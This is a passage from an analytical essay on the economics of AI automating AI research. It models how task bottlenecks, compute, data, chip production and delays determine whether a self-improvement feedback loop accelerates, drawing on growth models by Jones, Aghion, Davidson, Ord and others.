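At an automated share of 90%, immobility removes nine tenths of the potential gain, whatever σ is. Real laboratories probably fall between the two cases. A programmer displaced by AI may not be able to decide which line of research to pursue, and ten people deciding together will not decide ten times as well. If λ in Jones's equation is 0.5, a hundredfold rise in effort makes research only ten times faster.

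The last few tasks to be automated matter more than the first ones. Raising the automated share of tasks from 90% to 99% multiplies research effort by as much as raising it from zero to 90%, although it involves only a tenth as many tasks.

### How much smarter machines add

No machine has unlimited output. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) models the case where AI has limited output but is much better than people at its share of the tasks. A research team divides a fixed budget between machines and people, and uses a machine for a task only if that costs less than paying a person. Progress then depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how good they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are, which σ measures.

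As the AI's productivity goes to infinity, Benjamin Jones's equation gives the same gain as the formula for researchers who can move, because the team uses the money it saves to hire people for the remaining tasks. When the AI's advantage is finite, the gain is smaller. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0.5, research goes 6.8 times faster when AI is ten times as cost-effective as people at those tasks, 28 times faster when it is a hundred times as cost-effective, and 61 times faster when it is a thousand times as cost-effective. The limit is 100 times faster, however cost-effective the AI becomes at those tasks.

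Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that people should think about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task. Benjamin Jones's model has a measure of this. If machines become 1% more productive at the tasks they already do, research speeds up by 1% times the machines' share of research spending. In the example, that share falls from 74% when AI is ten times as cost-effective as people to 22% when it is a thousand times as cost-effective. People do only a tenth of the tasks in both cases, but in the second they account for most of the spending.

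A closed loop accelerates only if r × m is above one, and this result gives m, the percentage rise in research effort when A rises by 1%. If that rise in A makes AI 1% more productive at its tasks, m equals the machines' share of spending. Chan and colleagues use an r of 1.39, so that share has to be above 72%. If σ is below one and AI never learns new tasks, the share keeps falling as the AI improves, so a closed loop must eventually slow down.

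An AI company could look for this share in its own accounts, but it would have to leave out most of its spending on chips, because a smarter AI does not make the chips that run experiments any faster. The relevant spending is on inference compute for AI that does research, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on it.

### One-off gains and lasting ones

A one-time increase in the automated share affects growth differently from a continuing increase. Suppose a laboratory automates 90% of its tasks at once and no more after that. With σ at 0.5, research effort jumps a hundredfold and A rises quickly for a while. But ideas get harder to find as A rises, so growth gradually slows. Aghion and colleagues show that it eventually returns to its earlier rate. If r is 1, A stays a hundred times higher than it would have been without the automation. In Romer's special case, where ideas never get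 harder to find, the same jump would raise growth permanently.

If machines take over 5% of the remaining human tasks every year, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer tasks, and after 14 years each remaining task has twice as many people working on it. At σ = 0.5, effort then grows by 10% a year. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, A also grows by 10% a year if β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 1. The automated share approaches 100% without reaching it, and growth stays steady as long as machines remain plentiful.

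For growth to accelerate in a closed loop, automation has to keep up with the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Each doubling of A must multiply research effort by more than 2^(1/r), which is 1.65 when r is 1.39. Suppose AI is already so productive that only the human tasks hold research back. At σ = 0.5, effort is then proportional to one over the square of the human share of tasks. To multiply effort by 1.65, AI has to take over about 22% of the tasks people still do with each doubling of A. The figure is 29% if σ is 0.3, and 39% if σ is 0.5 and people cannot move between tasks. A laboratory could check its own rate by listing the tasks its staff still do each time efficiency doubles.

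Aghion and colleagues also worked out the conditions for two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on any given date. This happens if machines do every task in the production of goods while technology continues to improve at a steady pace. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by some date. This happens if machines do every task in research and β is below one. When λ is 1, β below one is the same threshold as r > 1 in Eth and Davidson's closed loop, even though Aghion and colleagues let the number of machines grow along with the economy.

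When σ is below one, reserving even a small share of tasks for people rules out both kinds of explosion. When σ equals one, partial automation can be enough to cause one. Suppose machines do half the tasks in both production and research, and β is 0.5. Output becomes infinite in finite time if a 1% improvement in technology raises the production of goods by more than 0.5% with the same workers and machines. Charles Jones later marked the last step of the published proof as wrong, but the economist Philip Trammell has supplied a correct one.

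### Weak links in the whole economy

Economists often use the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back everything else. In the preliminary draft *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) estimate how much weak links matter for the US economy. They set σ at 0.3, partly because studies of how easily machines replace labour almost always find values below one. As further evidence, they note that the share of business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen.

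The draft's first calculation assumes that AI does everything software now does, in unlimited amounts. Since software makes up about 2% of the economy, output would rise by about 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1% at σ = 0.3. If AI did all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, output would rise by only 18%. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) gives a figure of 19% from Charles Jones's published article, where cognitive labour accounts for half of all inputs. To get a similar gain from that larger share, the article's calculation must assume either stronger bottlenecks or a less capable AI.

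The 18% gain assumes that displaced workers don't move to other jobs. Office workers are half the workforce in this example. If they could all do the remaining jobs as well as the people already in them, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much productivity would have grown from 1950 to 2023 if machines had improved as they did but had never taken over any new tasks. At least 87% of the actual growth would have disappeared. This supports the claim that growth depends on a rising share of automated tasks, but the measurement behind it is weak, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms had automated in each decade. In their baseline estimate, machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, this lower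 bound falls to 0.1 points.

They run two simulations of the future in which automation speeds up the discovery of ideas and new ideas speed up automation. If machines continue to improve at their historical pace, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In the slower simulation, such tasks make no visible difference for the first 75 years, because automation has not yet reached them.

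These results are little help in estimating how fast AI can improve AI. In the simulations, research uses the same mixture of goods as the rest of the economy, so automation reaches both at the same speed. Jones and Tonetti's assumption excludes the case where AI takes over AI research decades before it can rewire a building or run a kindergarten. A laboratory's weak links are the tasks in its own research, and software makes up far more than 2% of its work. Even if the laboratory progressed quickly, the effects on the wider economy could still be slow.

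### Which research tasks might stay human

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) observes that computers invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Anthropic also reports large gaps in Claude's ability to choose problems. Cunningham and colleagues cite a "lack of taste" as one reason AI agents might help with only some parts of research. In a chapter for a 2025 workshop on the economics of science, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl emphasise the expertise scientists need to use AI well. Reviewing results may also stay with humans, since somebody has to decide which results to believe.

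AI systems do these things badly now, but that is little reason to think they cannot learn to do them. Tests of AI agents on research tasks can show how quickly the number of things they do badly is shrinking. AI may even have an advantage in choosing problems. Benjamin Jones notes that each researcher knows a shrinking share of human knowledge, while an AI can draw on many fields at once. Aghion and colleagues make a similar point but add that getting better at finding ideas does not increase the number left to find, so if good ideas are running out, they are running out for AI as well.

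Bottlenecks also strengthen the incentive to remove them. In the example with 100 tasks and σ at 0.5, doubling the output of the ten human tasks would have raised research effort by about 5% before AI arrived. After AI has taken over the other 90, the same improvement doubles research effort. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, make a similar argument about wages. As long as somebody can build machines for all the remaining work at some cost, rising wages will eventually make those machines profitable. Automation would therefore probably continue, but the argument doesn't establish how soon.

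A laboratory may also be able to redesign its research so that it no longer needs the missing skill. Jones and Tonetti give the example of tilling soil, which people did first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. The task stayed the same while the procedure changed. In AI research, a company that lacks the judgement to pick the best of 20 ideas could run a small test of all 20. It would then need less judgement but more experimental compute, so the bottleneck might only move from people to chips. How easily labour and compute can replace each other in AI research is a separate empirical question.

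Jones and Tonetti point out that σ describes a fixed set of automated tasks. Once firms can change which tasks they automate, machines replace labour more easily than σ alone suggests. A low estimate of σ may therefore describe research quite well over the next year but poorly over the next decade.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously economists take weak links. But people who accept the same framework can still make very different forecasts if they disagree about when the weak links will be automated. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Charles Jones does, and mainly for that reason predicts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The fastest scenario the post cites from Jones and Tonetti reaches 13%,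 which is higher than in their March draft. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model automation in several industries at once and also find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

Review differs from the other candidates because people might keep doing it even when AI could do it as well as they can. Trammell and Korinek mention the conjecture that people will remain in demand as the final judges of the values that AI systems should follow. How much this would slow research depends on how many qualified reviewers a company could find. Suppose people keep 1% of research tasks and σ is near zero. If everyone AI displaces can help review, research effort can still rise a hundredfold, but if only the original reviewers can do it, effort does not rise at all.

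## Models in which compute, data and other industries respond

Progress in AI can speed up even when the closed loop is too weak to accelerate on its own. Companies add chips and researchers every year, and when AI does part of the research, each addition improves the AI, which then contributes more to the research. The gain can be large, but it lasts only as long as the additions continue. If better AI itself brings in more chips and data, for instance because customers pay for it, the additions may continue and the loop may accelerate.

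### Outside inputs that grow on their own

Suppose research effort depends on AI and human researchers in this way:

R = (A·K)^s · L^(1−s)

Here K is inference compute, so A·K is the effective number of AI researchers, and L is the number of human researchers. The exponent s is the share of research tasks that AI does. The formula multiplies the contributions of the two groups, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution σ of one.

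Let K and L both grow at rate g. Effort then grows at g plus s times the growth rate of A. Since A eventually grows at r times the growth rate of effort:

growth of A = r · (g + s × growth of A)

Solving for the growth of A gives:

growth of A = r·g / (1 − r·s)

The numerator is the growth that the same inputs would produce if AI did none of the research. The denominator accounts for the feedback from AI doing research. The formula holds when r·s is below one. If r·s is one or above and the inputs keep growing, A's growth rate keeps rising instead of reaching a steady value.

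The table shows how A changes when chips and staff triple every year and then stay constant for three more years, with r, λ and β all set to 1. The figures illustrate the formula and are not estimates for any real laboratory.

| AI's share of research tasks (s) | Yearly gain in A while inputs triple | First year after the freeze | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3-fold | 2.1-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.3-fold |
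| 0.5 | 9-fold | 4.4-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 0.8 | 243-fold | 41-fold | 8.2-fold | 4.4-fold |

None of these loops can accelerate by itself, and growth fades in all of them once the inputs stop growing. But with s at 0.8, growth is so fast at first that the third year still brings more progress than a normal year without AI.

Growth also takes time to build up. If AI's share jumps from zero to 0.8 and research effort on that day stays the same, A is growing 16-fold a year after 15 months and 81-fold a year after 30. Someone who watched only A would see two and a half years of accelerating progress, even though the loop cannot sustain any acceleration. An analyst therefore has to subtract the contribution of new chips and staff to find out whether a real speed-up sustains itself.

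The formula becomes hard to believe near its limit. Raising s from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the yearly gain from 243-fold to 59,049-fold. Long before gains became that large, some research task would probably become a bottleneck, and with σ below one, extra AI work contributes less as AI becomes plentiful. The inputs cannot keep growing at this rate either, since a company with 1,000 researchers that tripled its staff every year would employ 59 million after a decade.

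### Multiplying along a loop and adding the loops

In the formula above, g is taken as given. To explain the supply of chips, a model has to include sales, investment and factories, and its equations soon become hard to follow. Cunningham and colleagues draw such models as graphs. Each variable is a point, and an arrow labelled with an elasticity runs from each input to the variable it affects. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. When A is the only quantity that accumulates, the strengths of the loops can be added, and A accelerates by itself if the total is above one.

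In their baseline graph, A affects the flow of new improvements by two routes. In the first, past improvements directly make further ones easier or harder to find, an effect with an elasticity of 1−β in Jones's equation. The second, which they call the core feedback loop, runs from A to AI capabilities and then to the flow of improvements.

Suppose the direct arrow has a strength of 0.4, a 1% rise in A raises capabilities by 0.8%, and a 1% rise in capabilities raises the flow of improvements by 0.5%. The core loop has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Adding the direct arrow brings the total to 0.8, so growth fades. If AI becomes more useful to researchers, so that a 1% rise in capabilities raises the flow of improvements by 0.8% instead, the total becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.04 and growth accelerates.

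This test can be applied without knowing the full equation for research. Cunningham and colleagues consider it far from obvious how capabilities, people and chips combine into new algorithms, but an AI company might still be able to measure how much research speeds up when its models improve by a given amount. This elasticity may be different next year, so the measurement describes only the present.

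A fixed input, such as experimental compute or data, can act as a bottleneck in the graph. Adding one creates no new loop, so the condition looks the same as before, but the input can weaken the arrows around it as everything else grows. Cunningham and colleagues cite several papers with forecasts that a shortage of good data will weaken the arrow into capabilities. They also cite one with the opposite view, based on the finding that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from existing data.

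### When more than one stock accumulates

When better AI leads to more chips, both software and chips accumulate, and simply adding the loops together can give the wrong answer. The following elasticities are again only an illustration.

| | If software rises by 1% | If the stock of chips rises by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| The flow of new software rises by | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| The flow of new chips rises by | 0.5% | 0.6% |

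Software and chips would each slow down on their own; for software, this is because its feedback strength of 0.7 is below one. The loop from software to chips and back has a strength of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Adding this to 0.7 gives 0.95, which still looks too weak because it is below one.

That sum counts the effect through chips only once, but extra chips help to bring in more chips, which bring in still more. Including all these rounds multiplies the effect through chips by 1/(1−0.6), or 2.5. This raises the total to about 1.33, so the system as a whole accelerates even though neither part could do so alone.

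Many stocks are hard to track without matrices, so Cunningham and colleagues use a general test from Davidson and colleagues. They write the elasticities as a matrix, as in the table, and compute its dominant eigenvalue. If software rises by 1% and chips by 0.9%, the flow of new software rises by 1.15% and the flow of new chips by 1.04%. Both flows rise by about 1.15 times as much as their own stocks, and that common factor is the dominant eigenvalue. The system accelerates if the eigenvalue is above one. If the two cross-links are 0.3 instead of 0.5, the eigenvalue is only about 0.95 and growth fades.

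Growth can accelerate slowly even when the eigenvalue is above one. In the accelerating example, each doubling of software takes about 10% less time than the last. Once the growth rates of software and chips rise in step, a tenfold increase in both rates requires an 8-million-fold improvement in software and 1.4 million times as many chips. Physical limits would probably stop the process well before then.

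### Whose output pays for the chips

Cunningham and colleagues model an economy in which AI capabilities raise output, and output pays for more compute and generates more data. Growth accelerates if three contributions add up to more than one. The first is the core loop, divided by β to allow for ideas getting harder to find. The second is the loop through training compute and data, which improve capabilities directly, and the third is the loop through the compute that companies use for research. The second and third are proportional to the elasticity of output with respect to AI capabilities, so they are zero if better AI doesn't raise output.

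Suppose the core loop contributes 0.6, and the economic loops together contribute 1.3 times the elasticity of output to capabilities, which is the percentage by which output rises when capabilities rise by 1%. The total passes one if this elasticity is above about 0.31. The total is 0.63 for a whole economy with an elasticity of 0.02, and 1.25 for a single AI company whose revenue has an elasticity of 0.5.

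The same technology can thus pass the test for one company and fail it for the economy. Cunningham and colleagues allow both readings of the test. One company can grow without noticeably raising the price of chips, though part of its new revenue may come from rivals, who then buy fewer chips. If all AI companies grow together, they bid up the price until chipmakers build more factories.

The condition also assumes that investment in compute and data rises in proportion to output. Companies can currently increase investment faster than that by borrowing, or by persuading investors to pay for chips years before any revenue arrives. This makes the stock of chips grow faster for a while, but it is partly a bet on future feedback. If AI earns less than investors expected, the extra growth stops.

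One of the economic loops needs no algorithmic progress. Better AI raises economic output, the extra output pays for more training compute, and that compute produces better AI. If this loop were strong enough, capabilities would accelerate even if companies kept using the same training recipe. Cunningham and colleagues leave out the economic loops when estimating whether AI progress is accelerating today, partly because they expect the larger ones to be slower.

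### Software, chip technology and chip production

Money can buy more of today's chips, but AI can also help to design better ones. The research organisation Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production respectively. The software loop needs no new hardware. The chip-technology loop needs factories to make the new designs, but not necessarily more factories. The production loop requires AI to help build and run more factories, along with the mines and power stations that supply them.

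A simplified model shows how the three combine. Effective compute is the product of software efficiency, computation per chip and the number of chips, so its growth rate x is the sum of their growth rates. Suppose AI does all software research, and research effort is proportional to effective compute. Software then eventually grows at r·x. If AI does a share p of chip research, and chip research has returns of r_chip, AI's contribution to the growth of computation per chip is p·r_chip·x. Let the stock of chips grow by q% when effective compute rises by 1%. Adding the three contributions to the growth that comes from outside gives:

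x = outside growth / (1 − (r + p·r_chip + q))

This is the multiplier from the start of the section with more feedback in the denominator. The strengths of the three loops add because they all feed the same quantity, and x accelerates without limit if the sum is above one.

In the next table, the returns to chip research are 5, meaning that 1% more research effort eventually raises computation per chip by 5%. That is high for research in general but perhaps not for chips, since for decades computation per chip grew much faster than the effort to improve it.

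| What AI improves | Sum of the loops | Effect on outside growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software only (r = 0.7) | 0.70 | Multiplied by 3.3 |
| Software, and 5% of chip research | 0.95 | Multiplied by 20 |
| The same, and the stock of chips responds slightly (q = 0.1) | 1.05 | No steady rate: growth accelerates |

A software loop that fizzles by itself may therefore still be part of a larger loop that accelerates. But if r is 0.4 instead of 0.7, the last row adds up to 0.75, and the chip industry's contribution is far too small to make the larger loop accelerate.

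Unlike the other two loops, chip production doesn't depend on new ideas. Two identical factories make twice as many chips as one. If machines did all the work of making chips, including building the factories and the machines themselves, q would be close to one until land, energy or raw materials ran short, and almost any contribution from software would raise the sum above one. This is a narrower version of the Type I explosion of Aghion and colleagues, in which machines do every task in production while technology improves. But the chip loop needs machines that can do physical work throughout a long supply chain, whereas the software loop needs only AI that can do research on a computer. Factories also take years to build, so the chip loop would start slowly even if its feedback were strong.

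### A simulated singularity within six years

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* treats the economy as a network of research sectors. In each sector, ideas get harder to find, as in Jones's equation. But research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive, as better chips do for software. Davidson and colleagues call this channel the technological feedback loop. There is also an economic channel, in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth is faster than exponential when the two channels together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns to ideas. In the notation of Cunningham and colleagues, this means that the dominant eigenvalue is above one.

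Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. If AI automates all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity, meaning infinite output, within six years. The six years are counted from when that automation happens, which the simulation doesn't predict.

The effect of automating 5% of chip research depends on r, the returns to software research. In the simplified model above, this automation adds 0.25 to the sum. If r is 1.39, as Chan and colleagues calculate, software explodes on its own, and automating chip research only makes this happen sooner. If r is 0.6, the sum is 0.85 and 5% is not enough, unless sales of AI pay for many more chips. Other industries decide the outcome only when r is too low for software to explode on its own but high enough for their contribution to make up the difference. Eth and Davidson's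 range for a loop with constant hardware, from 0.5 to 2, includes all three cases.

The 5% figure is a stronger assumption than it looks, because it contributes a permanent loop only if AI work can replace other research work without limit. Suppose σ is 0.5 in chip research, and AI does 5% of the tasks in unlimited amounts but never learns any others. Even if the displaced researchers can move to the other tasks, research effort rises by at most 11%. With returns of 5, computation per chip would eventually be 67% higher than without AI, and AI would add nothing further. The result of Davidson and colleagues still holds with bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks fast enough, so the speed of that takeover matters far more than the initial 5% when there are bottlenecks.

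The date of the singularity depends on how far the feedback exceeds the threshold. Suppose software in a single loop starts out tripling every year. It reaches infinity in six years if each doubling takes about 10% less time than the one before, and in 12 years if each takes only 5% less. If doubling times stay the same, it never does. A modest error in estimating the feedback can therefore move the predicted date by many years or mean that no singularity occurs, and trends in AI progress are not enough to estimate the feedback to within a few per cent.

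Progress toward such a singularity would also look unremarkable for longer than one might expect. In the six-year version, software improves 9-fold a year after three years, 27-fold after four and 729-fold after five. The calculation is most reliable for the early years, because growth is then still close to rates that researchers have observed. A reader who doubts the singularity can still accept that the feedback might make progress two or three times faster within a few years.

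Davidson and colleagues' strongest result is the general one, that AI progress could accelerate even if software research does not accelerate on its own. Their six-year figure is one point in a wide range, and it depends on estimates of the same returns to research that make the closed loop uncertain.

### Data as a by-product of work

Data are less interchangeable than chips. A company can move its chips from a chatbot to a medical model overnight, but it can't use customer service records to train the model in surgery. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) therefore gives every task in the economy its own stock of data. Each unit of work on a task adds to that stock, whether a person or a machine does it, and the data never wear out. A machine's productivity at a task rises as the task's stock of data to the power η (eta), which is below one because each extra record raises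 productivity by less than the last. People's productivity stays constant, and firms use whichever is cheaper, so workers produce data that later allow machines to replace them.

Farboodi and colleagues show that machines stay concentrated in the tasks that already have plenty of data only if tasks replace each other very easily, with σ above 1/η. Firms then put more and more of their machines into those tasks, which generates even more data there, and people keep doing the other tasks. When σ is at most 1/η, the economy moves towards full automation. Since η is below one, this includes every case with bottlenecks. As machines become very good at some tasks, those tasks need a smaller share of the machines, and firms send the others to the tasks that hold up production, where they generate the missing data.

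In the previous section's models, bottlenecks slow growth by leaving work to people. Here they also direct machines towards that work, so the human share shrinks to nothing, although it does so slowly. A simplified case with similar tasks and a fixed stock of machines shows the speed. Data D accumulate in proportion to output, and output is proportional to D^η:

dD/dt ∝ D^η, so D eventually grows as t^(1/(1−η))

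The share of tasks that people do is inversely proportional to the machines' productivity, D^η, so it falls as t^(−η/(1−η)). If η is 0.5, the human share is proportional to 1/t. If people do 10% of the tasks after ten years, they do 5% after 20 years and 2.5% after 40. If η is 0.2, each halving takes 15 times as long as all the time before it. Data alone could not sustain the constant yearly reduction of 5% that kept growth steady in the example from Aghion and colleagues.

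Whether data are a bottleneck depends on capital, because the data loop is weak when the stock of machines is fixed but explosive when firms can build more. Once machines do nearly everything, output is roughly proportional to D^η times the number of machines. Data and machines both accumulate in proportion to output, so a 1% rise in both raises both flows by (1+η)%. The dominant eigenvalue is 1+η, which is above one however small η is. Farboodi and colleagues prove more generally that growth explodes in finite time even if tasks depend strongly on one another, extra data bring steeply diminishing returns and machines wear out quickly.

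The proof depends heavily on one of the model's assumptions. Computer scientists have found that a language model's prediction error falls as a power of the amount of training data. Farboodi and colleagues assume that economic productivity is the inverse of this error, perhaps raised to some power, so productivity can rise without limit. They call this assumption substantial. If a surgical robot can only become so good at surgery, however many operations it records, the machines' productivity has a ceiling and the extra η eventually disappears. The eigenvalue then falls to one, and explosive growth needs another source of improvement.

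Data from one task can also help with others. AI researchers call this transfer learning, and they disagree about how much of it occurs. In the model, if a chain of these spillovers connects every task to every other, full automation eventually follows for any values of σ and η. But Farboodi and colleagues describe how the spillovers may be concentrated in a "core" of data-rich sectors that mostly improve one another, with little reaching the rest of the economy. Automation can then be almost complete in the core long before it begins elsewhere.

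AI research is a plausible candidate for the core, because its tasks leave digital records and a program can often check the result. In many other kinds of work, AI still isn't good enough for people to generate the data by using it, so companies hire lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce examples. Farboodi and colleagues expect this to be a temporary problem of getting started. They also find that the market accumulates the wrong mixture of data, because each firm ignores how its data benefits others. When bottlenecks are strong, a planner would at first put more machines into the data-poor tasks than firms do, and would begin automating those tasks sooner.

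### Faster research without broader abilities

Such a core could make AI research accelerate while most other uses of AI improve at an ordinary pace. Cunningham and colleagues represent this by splitting capabilities into narrow ones, which help to find better algorithms, and broad ones, which produce economic output. The core feedback loop runs only through the narrow capabilities, so the condition for A to accelerate does not include the broad ones.

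Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they gain from each improvement in A and whether that gain shrinks. Suppose the loops through narrow capabilities add up to 1.2, so A accelerates. If the elasticity of broad capabilities with respect to A falls by 0.3% whenever A rises by 1%, the total for broad capabilities is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below 1, so their growth slows. Once A has risen 32-fold, it grows twice as fast as at the start, but broad capabilities grow 29% more slowly.

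Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Ordinary growth in training compute might be enough to make AI better than people at improving algorithms, while a shortage of data holds it back in practical work. But AI may also improve quickly wherever results are easy to check, including in much of mathematics and programming, and some of what it learns there may carry over to other work. Even within AI research, they expect AI to help more with making models cheaper to run, where tests are quick and need few resources, than with new network designs, which take many resources to verify.

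Whether AI capabilities are narrow or broad matters more for the open loops than for the closed one. A closed software loop can accelerate on narrow capabilities alone. The loops through chips and data need customers who pay for AI, or AI that can help design chips and run factories, and most of that takes broad capabilities. If broad capabilities stall while research speeds up, the economic loops weaken, and the supply of chips grows only as fast as investors and existing customers allow. Programming is a partial exception because it is useful in AI research and valuable to customers. An AI company that sold little except programming tools could still pay for many chips, so a narrow acceleration would not necessarily run short of compute.

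## How delays limit the speed of the loop

A feedback loop strong enough to accelerate can still take years to get going. An improvement helps the next round of research only after somebody has tested it, trained it into a model and put that model to work. The standard growth equations leave out this delay. In Jones's equation, a gain in A raises research effort instantly, as if every AI researcher got better as soon as a new idea was found.

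### Steps instead of a smooth curve

Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* models growth in steps instead of as a smooth curve. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the feedback builds up in steps of that length. A smooth equation describes such short steps well, but in AI research the steps can last months or years.

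Let A_n be the level of AI after n trips round the loop. Each trip adds an amount f that depends on the current level:

A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)

Suppose f(A) is A² and A starts at 1. Under the matching smooth equation, dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each trip around the loop takes one unit, A has only doubled by then. It reaches 6, 42 and 1,806 after the next three trips, and about 3.3 million after the fifth. The doubling time still shrinks towards zero, but A is finite at any finite time because it has grown by a finite number of finite steps.

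To place the steps in real time, Ord gives each trip its own generation time, T_n, and proves that A reaches infinity by some finite date exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- A_n eventually exceeds every limit.

The first condition means that infinitely many trips fit into a finite period, and the second that their total gain grows without limit. A singularity requires both. If the nth trip takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit, so no gain per trip is large enough to produce a singularity. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and adding 1/n to A on each trip is enough. But A then takes about 100 years to become infinite, and after the first million trips it has risen by only about 14. The theorem can therefore be used to determine whether a singularity occurs, but it is of little use for predicting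 the next decade.

Only a narrow range of smooth equations, such as dA/dt = A log A, produce growth that accelerates forever without reaching infinity in finite time. When AI improves in steps, accelerating growth usually takes this form, because the time between generations is unlikely to shrink to zero. For example, if AI improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on, growth accelerates forever but A is finite on every date. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period cannot settle whether a singularity lies ahead, since both conditions concern the entire future of the loop.

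### Generations that get shorter

Ord illustrates the role of generation time with an idea from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI does all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The total is:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

Speed doubles infinitely often in those four years, so both conditions hold. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec later found that the total time can be finite even if speed doesn't double with each generation. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the generation times are 2, 0.5, 0.22 and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the total is infinite.

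The original version, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), uses smooth equations. Computing power per dollar doubles every four years when the community of computer scientists is its normal size. A fixed yearly budget buys artificial computer scientists, who make the price of computing fall faster. The size of the community becomes infinite after roughly 5, 11 or 22 years, depending on the budget. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but thought growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely in the 11-year version.

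If no generation can take less than three months, the sequence becomes 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 years and so on, and speed no longer becomes infinite in year four. From then on, it doubles four times a year, which is 16-fold annual growth. After ten years, computers are about 540 million times faster, compared with 32 times faster if each doubling had continued to take two years. A floor of one year would limit growth to twofold a year, while a floor of one month would allow about 4,000-fold.

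These rates also depend on each generation bringing only one doubling. In the A² example, every step takes equally long, but growth keeps accelerating because each gain is larger than the last. Ord finds a fixed percentage gain per generation quite plausible once research is fully automated. AI progress would then accelerate while AI shortened the generations, grow at a steady exponential rate once they ran at machine speed, and later level off. Society might struggle to cope even with the steady phase, since at ten times the human pace each year would bring a decade of progress.

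### A reproduction number for AI research

An epidemic spreads if each infection causes more than one new infection. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for improvements in AI:

R_AI = χ · a / h

Here a is how much a small gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, χ (chi) is the share of that potential that survives testing, training and deployment, and h is how much harder the same gain makes further research. Burtsev writes h as σ, but it is unrelated to the elasticity of substitution. Suppose a 1% better AI could raise research productivity by 4%, half of this survives, and further research becomes 1% harder. R_AI is then 0.5 × 4 / 1 = 2. Small improvements lead to larger ones if R_AI is above one, and their effects die out if it is below one.

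If AI does all the research and capability is defined as the logarithm of A, R_AI equals the returns to research r, so the threshold is the familiar one. The model's additions are the pipeline and the delay.

The surviving share χ can be high even when people take part in the loop, for example if a company's staff quickly check and adopt the AI's ideas. An automated pipeline has a low χ if its results keep failing their tests. The share may also fall as output grows if reviewers or the chips used for experiments cannot keep up. In the example, R_AI drops to one if only a quarter of the potential gain survives.

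The delay τ (tau) is the time until an improvement returns as greater research productivity. It has no effect on whether R_AI is above one, but it limits how fast improvements can compound. A company with more research effort exploits each new model sooner. With enough effort, it does almost at once everything the model makes possible, and then has to wait for the next one. A small lead, meaning the distance between actual progress and what it would have been without some improvement, then multiplies by R_AI once per delay. Its growth rate approaches:

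ln(R_AI) / τ

For R_AI = 2 and τ = 0.5 years, this is 0.69/0.5, or about 1.39 a year, so the lead quadruples every year. A 1% advantage in efficiency becomes about 4% after one year and 17% after two. If τ is three months, the lead grows 16-fold a year, as in the example with a three-month floor.

Extra research effort helps less and less as the rate approaches this limit. Suppose h is 1 and efficiency currently rises 2.7-fold a year. With a half-year delay and R_AI at 2, a small lead grows 1.7-fold a year. The lead grows 3.2-fold a year if research throughput is ten times higher, and 3.9-fold if it is a hundred times higher. Without any delay, ten times the throughput would raise the lead's growth from 2.7-fold to about 22,000-fold a year. With the returns of 1.39 that Chan and colleagues use, a half-year delay keeps the lead's growth below twofold a year, however many chips the company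 buys.

The half-year delay is Burtsev's assumption, and the paper has no direct estimates of a, χ or h. Its simulations still show that weak feedback can matter. AI reaches two arbitrary capability markers after 24 and 96 years without feedback, and after about 21 and 74 years with feedback that never lifts R_AI above one. If R_AI stays above one only for a while, AI may still end up far more capable than it would otherwise have been.

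### Laboratories that accelerate only together

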